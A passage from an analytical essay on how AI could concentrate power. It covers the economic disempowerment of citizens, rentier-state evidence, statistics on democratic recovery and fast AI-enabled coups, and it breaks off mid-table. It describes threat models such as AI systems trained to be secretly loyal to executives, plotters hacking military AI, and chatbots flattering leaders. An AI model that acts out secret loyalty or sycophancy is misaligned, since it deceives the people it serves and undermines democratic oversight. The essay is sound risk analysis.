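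Companies make what people want because people spend their wages on it. Consumer spending is around 70% of American GDP. A company that has a person approve every purchase will be slower than a competitor that leaves purchasing to AI, and may lose business until it does the same. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which makes them easier to replace. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could be doing well shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

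Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful one going. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Some of those models take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

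AI could reduce the state's need for citizens' taxes and for human soldiers and police officers. It could also draft and interpret laws, which could become so complex that people would need AI to understand them.

These systems may not correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay an income to people who had lost their jobs, for example, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it. This would move the problem from the economy to the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their sales.

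This kind of drift can happen without anyone seeking power, and it may not leave power with a few people. If AI systems' decisions became too fast and complex for their owners to follow, executives and ministers would lose control along with everyone else. Citizens would be as powerless as under an oligarchy, and there would be no ruling group for them to remove.

Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen, whereas 80,000 Hours summarizes their thesis as saying it is inevitable. Much depends on how far keeping people in charge puts a company or country at a competitive disadvantage. Rich democracies already impose minimum wages and safety rules that raise companies' costs, and not all of them have had to abandon these rules to compete. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressure will grow as countries give up more by keeping people in charge, and that the most powerful economies may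 be those whose people have the least influence.

History also complicates this argument, because a ruler who needs people may try to control them instead of giving them a say. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive. But they also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose research traces many early public school systems to rulers who wanted a more obedient population after internal conflict.

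### The intelligence curse

Some governments get most of their money from a source other than their citizens' work, such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put every government in this position. A state that taxes its people has a reason to invest in good schools and fair courts, because they help people earn more. It loses that reason if it taxes AI companies instead.

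AI could weaken citizens' bargaining power more than oil does. Oil runs out and its price falls, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) adds that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a basic income for them. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

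Some rentier states look after their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong at least about Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which was also an autocracy and had similar resource income per person, they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to how much rulers fear a revolt, because rulers who fear one spend more on welfare. If they are right, Oman's rulers still had to please their people despite having oil money. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to reduce rulers' fear of revolt.

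### What oil has done to democracy

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that earlier research mostly compared different countries over short periods. Oil-rich countries may be less democratic for other reasons. They therefore followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back.

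Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often with a higher threshold for oil production. Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant countries grew more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross replied that countries without oil had made much more progress.

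They attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers could use the income to lower taxes and reward supporters. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) also finds that the harm comes from government revenue rather than from resource income as such. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Many oil producers are in the Middle East and North Africa, and that region's history may account for part of the pattern.

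If Andersen and Ross are right, the AI industry today looks more like the oil industry before 1970, because private companies own the leading models and keep the profits. While that continues, governments will depend more on those companies than on income of their own. The intelligence curse would begin when governments collected most of their revenue from AI, but they would also have to do that to share the gains with people who had lost their jobs.

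Most of this evidence concerns autocracies that failed to become democracies, whereas the worry about AI is that democracies will decay. The evidence on decay is more encouraging. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that had not. Oil lowered democracy in most of them, by 8% on average, but did not harm countries that were already highly democratic. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a resource curse only when they did not account for the institutions that existed beforehand. Even a weaker democracy may cope. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge recent oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts, although the boom is still young.

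The harm oil does to democracy may also be reversible. Among 36 countries whose oil production fell for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic ten years after production peaked than at the peak. This is less reassuring about AI, because nobody expects its output to decline.

### Whether Norway is a reassuring example

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found large oil reserves, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Hadshar accepts that strong institutions may explain this, but suggests that Norway may instead have stayed democratic because it never depended on oil as heavily as some other producers. By her estimates, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects AI eventually to provide nearly all government revenue.

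Her figures give the right order but leave out a lot of variation. Saudi Arabia got about 60% of its revenue from oil in 2024, while Kuwait gets around 90%. Norway's share changes with energy prices and rose above 30% when gas prices soared in 2022. The revenue share overstates how much the Norwegian government depends on oil, because the government puts the money in a national fund and plans to spend only the expected return, about 3% of the fund a year. Ordinary taxes therefore still pay for most of the budget.

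Norway's experience therefore doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if its people contributed almost nothing, but it does show that a government can limit its own dependence on a windfall. Norway's politicians adopted the spending rule in 2001, while they still needed taxpayers.

### What current figures show

Current data don't show the chain of events we would expect if automation were already weakening citizens' bargaining power: AI reducing labour's share of income, governments relying less on taxes from workers, and governments paying less attention to citizens as a result.

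Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American GDP as stable at around 60% for over a century. A narrower measure, labour's share of output in businesses other than farms, had fallen to about 54% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 came before companies had language models, and economists have also blamed global trade, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies.

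Tax revenue has not shifted from workers to companies. Taxes on personal income and payrolls provided more than four-fifths of American federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. The corporate share fell from about 11% to 9%, partly because a new law let companies deduct investment sooner. That includes spending on data centres, so the AI boom may be reducing corporate tax for now. (Personal income tax also covers investment gains, so these figures do not separate labour from capital cleanly.)

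The nearest thing to an early sign is in employment data. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. If AI is the cause, it has made some young people less valuable to employers. The fall in employment is far too small to change what the government needs from its citizens as a whole.

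### Whether the vote is enough

Pensioners don't work, yet governments court them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Qureshi raised this objection in the 80,000 Hours interview. American history supports it by showing that people can keep a right after the bargain that produced it has ended. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age to 18, partly because it seemed unjust to conscript people who could not vote. Conscription ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote.

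Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a say could change quickly once AI writes much of what people read. She fears that even if elections continue, leaders who no longer need a thriving population might eventually stop caring whether people thrive. Qureshi found this more plausible over a generation or more.

Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because they live among workers who can strike and whose taxes pay for the state. No country has tested whether votes alone protect people when hardly anyone works. Still, the objection shows that people can lose economic leverage without losing political power. They would lose political power only if someone also weakened elections, courts or the press, or if voters stopped using them well.

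### Sharing the gains

Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on AI use, measured in tokens, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to. Acting early makes sense even if they keep that incentive, because AI companies will probably have more money for lobbying later.

A tax-funded income gives people money without restoring their leverage, since a government can cut it. Ownership may be safer. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, a government would have to seize property to stop the payments, which courts are used to preventing. However, Kulveit and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's warning that ownership may not preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats, for example, kept their estates during the industrial revolution but still lost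 influence to entrepreneurs.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the dividend depended on an annual decision by the legislature and the governor. Many voters were furious, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore full payments. Politicians still set the amount each year, usually below what the old formula would have paid.

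## Whether democracies recover, and how AI could prevent it

Alaskans who resented the cut to their dividend could elect a governor who promised to reverse it. Voters elsewhere have removed leaders who did far more damage, such as by filling the courts with loyalists or taking over the press. If countries usually recover from such damage, small steps towards concentrated power are less dangerous than they seem, because people who notice late can still undo them. Political scientists using the same data have reached very different conclusions about how often countries recover.

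### How often countries turn back

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched V-Dem's electoral democracy scores from 1900 to 2022 for declines that countries later reversed. They counted a decline if the score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 in total. If a rise of at least 0.1 began within five years of the end of the decline, they treated the fall and the rise as one episode, which they later called a U-turn. Five years gives most countries time to hold an election.

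The five-year limit is arbitrary, as they acknowledge. Argentina's military seized power in 1966 and again in 1976, and each regime lasted about seven years. Only the first recovery counts as a U-turn, because it began five years after the decline had ended, while the second began after six.

Nord and colleagues found 98 U-turns among 204 finished declines, or 48%. In 91 of the 98, the country's final democracy score was close to its earlier one or well above it. They therefore report that 93% of U-turns restored or improved democracy. If declines without a U-turn are included, the share falls to 45%.

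The record since the mid-1990s looks better. Countries reversed 32 (70%) of the 46 declines that had finished, compared with 42% before. In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, Levitsky and Way (2023) also argue that new authoritarian regimes are hard to consolidate. But another 40 declines were still under way at the end of 2022. With those included, the share reversed would be 37% if none of those countries turned back and 84% if all of them did.

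Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of the 40 unfinished declines will reverse if the recent rate holds. That is probably too hopeful, because declines that reverse quickly drop out of the unfinished group, while those under leaders who keep tightening control can stay in it for years.

In these episodes, the decline took 2.9 years on average, the score then stayed low for 2.4 years, and the recovery took 3.7. Many of the declines were coups or invasions, including the German occupation of Denmark. A country can reopen its parliament soon after occupiers leave, but Nord and colleagues expect recovery to take longer when a government has gradually taken over institutions and uses them for its own ends. The historical average may therefore underestimate how long recovery takes after a gradual concentration of power.

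A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem covers only declines that began in democracies. Of the 49 since 1994 with a known outcome, 41 led to a breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy at least briefly. Democracy then returned after 54% of those breakdowns. Including the eight cases without a breakdown, democracy survived or returned in roughly six in ten.

Timing seems to matter a great deal. On average, countries that recovered began to reverse the decline within about six years of its start. Among democracies that broke down, none whose decline lasted more than ten years had regained its earlier level of democracy, except possibly Bolivia, which was still recovering.

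### Whether recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examine whether democratic recoveries last. They consider only countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and they call a recovery enduring if the country's democracy score falls by no more than 0.05 over the following five years. By this test, 82% of recoveries before 1994 endured, but nearly 90% of those since then have failed. The two exceptions were Mali and Malawi, which both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

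These percentages are based on few cases. The article counts 21 recoveries since 1994, but five of them ended in 2022, too recently to tell whether they would last. Two of the remaining 16 lasted, so 88% failed. The article's percentages imply slightly different totals from the ones it states. Recoveries that ended a year or two earlier may cause a similar problem, because they could already have failed but could not yet have lasted five years.

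Both teams can be right about a hypothetical country whose score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs to 0.66, and then slips to 0.60 over the next three years. Nord and colleagues would record a full recovery because 0.66 is within 0.1 of the original score. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failure because the score then fell by 0.06, although that loss is too small to count as a decline under the rules that define a U-turn.

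Nord and colleagues also take the final score when it stops rising, which is often its highest point, so some later decline is likely. Their data include countries that were never democratic. According to Bianchi and colleagues, 36 of the 68 U-turns that restored roughly the earlier score began and ended below the level they count as democracy. Vox spoke to both teams and also concluded, in *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), that their findings conflict less than they seem to.

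The U-turn figures are good evidence that people can often stop a decline and remove the leader responsible, but not that the danger is then over. V-Dem's brief listed the United States with Brazil and Poland as democracies that had recently survived backsliding, but within a year the American score had fallen steeply. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* argues that few countries, if any, have regained the quality of democracy they had before backsliding.

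Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why democratic recoveries fail. Loyalists of the old leader keep their posts, and repressive laws stay in force. The new leaders may want to keep the powers they inherit. And foreign governments now give less money and diplomatic support to democracy abroad.

In Sri Lanka, both the former president's loyalists and his successor hindered democratic recovery. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, but allies of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, obstructed reform from inside the state. In 2018, Sirisena himself dismissed the prime minister and tried to install Rajapaksa in the job. He had to back down, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

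Zambia's recovery has also weakened. Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after the previous government had jailed him, and criticising the president soon stopped being a crime. His government has since prevented opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime. Nord and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026* cites Zambia as an example of how fragile U-turns can be. It also counts U-turns in 10 of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic, which means that much of the world's current progress could be equally fragile.

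### What stopped some leaders

In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell ask why some democracies survive executive aggrandizement. Survival is rare. In their online appendix, they count 10 declines since 1900 in which democracy survived, 65 in which it broke down and 17 that were unresolved. Five survivors remained after they excluded very short episodes, sudden power grabs and two cases that did not fit. They matched each survivor with a country where democracy broke down after starting to decline at about the same time and from a similar score.

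| Democracy survived | Starting score | Democracy broke down | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–75 | 0.66 | Sri Lanka, 1970–83 | 0.66 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–18 | 0.72 | India, 2000–17 | 0.74 |
| Ecuador, 2007–13 | 0.70 | Turkey, 2005–13 | 0.68 |
| South Korea, 2008–14 | 0.85 | Hungary, 2006–18 | 0.85 |
| Slovenia, 2011–21 | 0.87 | Hungary, 2006–18 | 0.85 |

Leaders used much the same methods whether democracy survived or broke down, such as restricting the media and civil society. But wherever democracy survived, the leader had made serious mistakes. Corruption or a badly run economy led to protests, and the leader then overestimated their own support and underestimated the institutions that could still act. Elections or impeachment followed. For example, South Korea's parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye in 2016 over a corruption scandal, and the Constitutional Court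 removed her the next year. Where democracy broke down, leaders more often escaped blame by turning voters against a scapegoat.

This explanation is discouraging because it makes a democracy's survival depend partly on the leader's errors. Errors are also easier to recognise once the leader has lost. Orbán and Erdoğan surely made bad decisions too, and might have looked equally careless if they had lost power sooner. Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they draw on only nine episodes.

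Moldova, one of the cases they left out, is closer to the kind of concentration that needs no ambitious president. A few rich politicians captured the state there between 2013 and 2017. In November 2014 the government secretly bailed out three banks that had lost money through corrupt lending, and someone burned or deleted many of the records. The following May the speaker of parliament leaked an investigator's report showing that more than $1 billion, about an eighth of the country's annual output, had gone missing. Moldovans could react only because of this leak. Mass protests brought down the government, and a court ruling gave voters back the right to choose the president directly.

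### Poland, Brazil and Hungary

Poland's Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023. It took control of public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws, with judges it favoured. The party lost its parliamentary majority in the October 2023 election, and Donald Tusk formed a coalition government. But the Tribunal obstructed his attempts to take politics out of public media. When parliament passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, tried to block them using his veto and the Tribunal itself.

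Tusk had few options because his coalition won 248 of the 460 seats, too few to override a presidential veto. An override takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone takes part. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency, so the veto stayed with an ally of the party. The magazine Geographical describes Poland's return towards democracy as slow but steady. A faster return might have required Tusk to ignore the Tribunal, which would have given a later government an excuse to ignore the courts too.

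Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. An independent electoral authority ran the vote and fought false claims about it. Even so, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to join a plan to keep him in office. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison.

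Some of the damage in Brazil was easy to undo. For example, the new government stopped threatening journalists as soon as it took office. Other effects remained. Bolsonaro had added 438 military personnel to senior posts, according to Bianchi and colleagues, and efforts to prosecute officers involved in the plot strained relations with the armed forces. Many Brazilians still believed his false claim that the election was rigged. Lula's allies lost badly in the 2024 local elections, and Bianchi and colleagues thought a coalition that included Bolsonaro's allies could win in 2026.

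Hungary is a harder test, because V-Dem had classed it as an autocracy since 2018. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, which had governed for sixteen years, and Orbán conceded. Tisza won more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by an electoral law that Fidesz had written to favour the largest party.

With that majority Magyar can do what Tusk could not, including amending the constitution and rewriting the laws on judges and the media. The election did not by itself remove the judges and officials Fidesz had appointed for long terms, or take newspapers and companies away from Orbán's associates. Magyar also inherited the power Orbán had used to weaken checks on the government. His party can change any rule in parliament without another party's consent, so Hungary will recover only if he accepts limits that nobody can force on him.

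Orbán's defeat is strong evidence that power was not entrenched in Hungary, even after sixteen years of mostly lawful changes in his favour. V-Dem's finding about declines longer than ten years concerns whether countries return to their earlier level of democracy, not whether they remove a leader. Hungary's current score is still far below its earlier level, so the defeat doesn't yet contradict that finding.

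### What recovery needs, and what AI could change

Nobody has studied a recovery in a country whose government relied heavily on AI, so we can only ask how AI might affect each of the conditions that mattered in past recoveries.

V-Dem's brief reports that protecting election integrity helped bring about almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. A ruling party could use AI to avoid defeat without falsifying the vote count, for example by finding the district boundaries that waste the most opposition votes or choosing which voters' registrations to challenge. AI could also help leaders judge public opinion more accurately. Indira Gandhi, who had ruled India under emergency powers since 1975, called an election in 1977 and lost. If her government had been able to analyse millions of private messages, she might have foreseen the defeat and not called the election.

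AI could also help democracies recover. An AI system trained to please its user might flatter a leader, as advisers often do, and make the leader even more overconfident and prone to mistakes. Opposition parties could use AI to compare results from thousands of polling stations with the official totals overnight. That would help only if the government let observers record the results, so AI probably gives a bigger advantage to whoever already controls the electoral office.

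**A united opposition.** Zambia's opposition won in 2021 partly through what Nord and colleagues call "underground" mobilisation against an increasingly repressive government. Automated surveillance could expose the organisers of such a campaign before election day. The government could also use it to learn which opposition leaders distrust one another, then divide them with bribes or rumours. But a poor party could use AI to write leaflets in every local language and plan a national campaign with few staff. This would reduce the ruling party's financial advantage, though the government could still arrest its opponents.

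Magyar won although Fidesz's allies controlled much of the Hungarian press. He campaigned in towns and villages across the country and reached voters directly through social media. A challenger would find this harder, especially in the last week of a campaign, if most people asked one or two AI assistants about politics and the government could pressure the assistants' owners. Independent assistants could help voters check a minister's claims, even if every large newspaper supported the minister.

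**Officials who accept the result.** The Brazilian commanders' refusal to join the plan to overturn the election mattered because the plan needed soldiers. If AI systems ran more of the security forces and obeyed the president personally, he would need fewer people to cooperate. If the systems were built to obey whoever the electoral court certified as the winner, they could make a handover safer than it is now. Somebody would have to write that rule before the disputed election and stop the losing president from changing it.

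AI could in one respect make it easier for courts to restore the rules after a change of government. In Sri Lanka, officials loyal to Rajapaksa obstructed his successor, Sirisena, whereas a new government could give an AI system new instructions in a day. That convenience would also tempt the new government to keep AI systems that carry out every order, along with the surveillance tools and combined databases the old government built. AI might have reduced the obstruction Sirisena faced, but also made his own attempt to seize control more likely to succeed. A company close to the old government might also run the systems, and the new government might be unable to replace it for years.

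Rich countries may have some protection that does not depend on any of these conditions. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* cites research from 1997 that found no democracy had failed with an average income above about $36,000 in 2025 prices. The United States is far above that level, and Hungary, the richest democracy to backslide into autocracy, was below it. But researchers disagree about why wealth protects democracy. If the reason is a large middle class and many independent companies, an AI boom that raised average income while concentrating it in a few firms might add no protection.

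### How the chances add up

Suppose a country's democracy has eroded but its leaders are not yet entrenched. Each year it has a 10% chance of recovering and a 2% chance that its leaders become entrenched. In the remaining 88% of cases nothing is settled, and the country faces the same chances the next year. The total probability of entrenchment is

0.02 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + …) = 0.02/(0.10 + 0.02) = 17%.

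If AI halved the chance of recovery to 5% and doubled the chance of entrenchment to 4%, the total would rise to 44%. All these rates are invented, and no study has measured AI's effect on recovery or entrenchment.

| Recovery per year | Entrenchment per year | Episodes that end in entrenchment | Average length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 17% | 8 years |
| 5% | 2% | 29% | 14 years |
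| 10% | 4% | 29% | 7 years |
| 5% | 4% | 44% | 11 years |

Only the ratio of the two rates affects how episodes end, so halving the chance of recovery is as harmful as doubling the chance of entrenchment. AI could therefore make permanent concentration more likely by making it harder for the opposition to win, even if it gave no leader a new way to stay in power. People might not notice, because the yearly chance of recovery would fall by only five percentage points.

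In the table, recovery is permanent, but the evidence on failed recoveries contradicts this. If half of all recoveries were followed by another episode with the same chances, the probability of eventual entrenchment would rise from 17% to 29% with the original rates, and from 44% to 62% with the worse ones. If every recovery led to another episode, entrenchment would eventually be certain, however small the yearly risk.

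The yearly chance of recovery probably doesn't stay constant either. V-Dem's brief suggests it falls sharply after about ten years. If it fell to zero then, 40% of episodes would end in entrenchment at the original rates and 66% at the worse ones. Most of the increase comes from countries where nothing decisive happened in the first ten years. Hungary's election shows that zero is too pessimistic, at least for removing the leader. Still, a government that used AI only to survive two more elections might gain a lot from the delay.

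## Comparing the risk from slow and fast AI progress

Hungarians had four elections in which to remove Orbán after he took power in 2010, and they succeeded at the fourth. If one AI project pulled far ahead of the others within months, people who wanted to restrain its leaders might not get even one election. But a dangerous period that lasts decades gives ambitious leaders more opportunities to seize power than one that lasts three years. To compare the risks of slow and fast progress, we need to know how likely a takeover is each year, how long the danger lasts and whether people could undo the result.

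### The fast route

A fast concentration of power would probably begin when one project automated AI research before its rivals did. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of AI systems at once, if each were as efficient as a human brain. Each might do a month's thinking or more in one day.

Only a few people might control these systems. Rising costs could drive out most competitors, or a government could merge the remaining projects into one for security reasons. Inside the leading project, AI could replace the researchers, and managers would probably restrict access to its dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design. A handful of executives or officials might then have far better AI than anyone else.

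Plotters could use AI to take over by force. Forethought describes them hacking an army's AI-controlled weapons, or secretly building their own in factories with no human workers who might reveal the plan. The force could be small. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that military coups succeed when soldiers come to expect them to. Plotters who capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them may win because nobody contradicts them. Davidson suggests that controlling a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

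A president could make many of his preparations openly and call them legitimate, but company executives would have to hide theirs. If they trained an AI system to be secretly loyal to them, a test invented years later might expose it. They would also need control over hundreds of different military systems. Davidson thinks they might see a serious risk of getting caught until late in a period of runaway progress.

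A company or country could also try to gain an overwhelming economic advantage. 80,000 Hours calls this "outgrowing the world" and points out that no company today earns even 1% of the world's income. Suppose a company reaches 1% and then doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. It would produce half of the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, yet governments would still have several years to tax the company or break it up.

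### How the two routes differ

| | Slow erosion | Fast seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in AI | Little or none needed | Usually a large lead over every rival |
| People involved | Many officials, companies and voters | A few executives or officials |
| Visibility | Many steps are public, but people dispute where they lead | Preparations may be secret, but the seizure is obvious |
| Length of exposure | Decades | Months or a few years |
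| Reversibility | Often possible for years, though recovery may not last | Very difficult if the new rulers control an automated army |

A gradual loss of power is easier to see than a sudden one, but its seriousness is harder to recognise. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people may struggle to distinguish ordinary corruption and lobbying from a change that could cost them their power permanently. Wars, unemployment and arguments about the rights of AI systems would also distract them.

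The difference in reversibility applies mainly before power is entrenched. AI that lets a ruler do without soldiers and workers would protect someone who took control over twenty years just as well as someone who took it in a week. Hadshar notes that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and that the Soviet Union lost out to rivals with different systems. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no such rivals. Even so, she is sceptical of claims that any regime would last forever.

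A seizure of power doesn't always require fast AI progress. Davidson told AXRP that a president could openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, arguing that command has always worked this way. The president would need political support, and perhaps tension with a rival country, but no special access to the best AI. Several companies with equally good models could supply the systems.

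### What the main writers say about speed

Davidson emphasises seizures of power, while Hadshar gives more weight to wealth and to whether people can understand what is happening. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that Davidson also takes those factors seriously, but that she considers them more important.

Hadshar says which dangers depend on the speed of AI progress. A company would need a very large burst of AI-driven progress to secretly build a robot army, but a head of state would not need one to make government AI personally loyal. Many of the economic dangers could come after a long period of gradual progress, and she thinks the loss of public understanding may matter more when progress is slower.

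Davidson is less sure that exclusive access to superhuman AI would be enough for a president to seize power without also placing loyal systems in the army. He told AXRP that this depends on how far one accepts the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up". His rough reasoning was that a plot might have to overcome two obstacles, with a 40% chance of success at each, though that would give 16%. He then wondered whether to add the chances of a company coup and a presidential one. The estimate covers both gradual and sudden takeovers, so it can't be used to judge which pace is safer.

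In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society slowly, because organisations take decades to absorb a major technology, however fast laboratories advance. This, they argue, leaves institutions time to adapt. But they also argue that if AI is a normal technology, dangers such as democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and concentrated power become far more important than the catastrophes people associate with superintelligence.

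In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible collapse. A "decisive" risk comes from an abrupt event, such as the escape of an uncontrollable superintelligence. An "accumulative" risk comes from smaller harms, such as manipulation and economic disruption, that gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down. Her subject is broader than concentrated power, and her distinction concerns how harm builds up, which could take many years even if AI advanced quickly.

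Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer slow progress but recommend that safety researchers focus on the fast case. If progress is fast, people will have less time to work on safety, so early work will matter more. By the same reasoning, someone might work on preventing coups even if they thought slow erosion was more likely.

### Whether rivals catch up

The best argument for slow progress is that it makes a lead less valuable. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival, and a single number can measure how capable an AI is. If that number doubles every two years, the company's AI is 19% more capable than its rival's, but if it doubles every two months, the company's AI is eight times as capable.

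Having several capable companies also allows new safeguards. Davidson told AXRP that two companies could have their AI systems check each other for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI operate a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut the robot down. A plot would then need both systems to be secretly loyal to the same people.

Rivalry between companies does much less to restrain a government that buys from all of them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Slow progress therefore protects better against a company seizing power than against a president gradually accumulating it.

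### Whether early harm leads to reform

Slow progress gives people more chances to learn from mistakes. Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt. That would be a small part of a thirty-year transition, but a very fast transition would be over sooner. 80,000 Hours warns that if progress is fast enough, elections could come too rarely to have much influence.

Workers might gain bargaining power for a while. Hadshar suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI could automate office work before robots could do manual work, which would raise the value of manual labour. Workers could use that period to demand stronger checks on power. But she worries that voters who fear for their incomes will demand better state handouts instead, and that very rich companies could buy off the people best placed to oppose them.

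People also have to learn the right lesson from early harm. A scandal over wrongful debts may lead to better rules for benefits but not for military AI. And if AI becomes more powerful every year for a decade without a disaster, people may dismiss warnings as alarmist.

### AI for courts, reporters and opposition parties

Checks on power might survive if the people who provide them had AI as good as the government's. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who can deny their opponents equally powerful AI gain a big advantage in political manoeuvring. Hadshar expects companies and governments to keep the best models, and they also have far more data than anyone else. A newspaper might have to use a public model that is a year old, which would be a serious handicap if progress is fast but a minor one if it is slow.

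Even with equally capable models, institutions differ in how much time AI can save them. Suppose an agency takes 330 days to issue a new rule, of which 300 are analysis and drafting. If AI cuts those 300 days to 30, the agency can issue a rule in 60 days. A lawsuit against the rule also takes 330 days, but only 30 of them are research and drafting. If AI cuts those to 3, the lawsuit still takes 303 days, because the agency's lawyers need time to reply and the judges have to hear both sides. In that time the agency can issue five more rules.

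Courts can narrow this gap by suspending a rule while they consider it, but somebody first has to notice the rule and persuade a judge that the case is urgent. Courts could also let AI decide routine cases, which would save more time but would give whoever controls the AI influence over the courts.

A government can also buy AI with taxes, including those of its opponents, while a newspaper has to pay from its own income and a court depends on a budget that politicians set. An AI supplier might hesitate to help an opposition party investigate the government if the government is its largest customer.

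Cheap AI could still help small organisations a great deal. A local newspaper could have a model read 1,000 city contracts of 15,000 words each for about $20, at the 2025 price used in the earlier example about reading people's messages. A reporter would have to check whatever the model found, but no local newspaper could afford to have people read all the contracts. But Hadshar acknowledges that software that helps citizens coordinate could also help people plan a coup.

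Slow progress makes it easier for courts and reporters to get good AI, but they also need money, access to government records and procedures that can keep up. If the executive gets these improvements first, courts and reporters could be further behind it after twenty years of slow progress than they were at the start.

### An example of exposure over time

Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance each year of beginning to erode. The chance that it begins to erode within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. In the earlier example of recovery and entrenchment, 17% of such episodes ended in entrenchment at the original rates, and 44% did if AI made recovery harder and entrenchment easier. The risk that slow erosion begins within 20 years and ends in entrenchment is therefore a little under 6% at the original rates, or about 15% if AI changes them in this way.

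Suppose the danger on the fast route lasts three years, with a 5% chance each year that a small group seizes power permanently. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. All these rates are invented, and the table shows how changing some of them affects the total risk.

| Assumptions | Slow erosion | Fast seizure |
|---|---|---|
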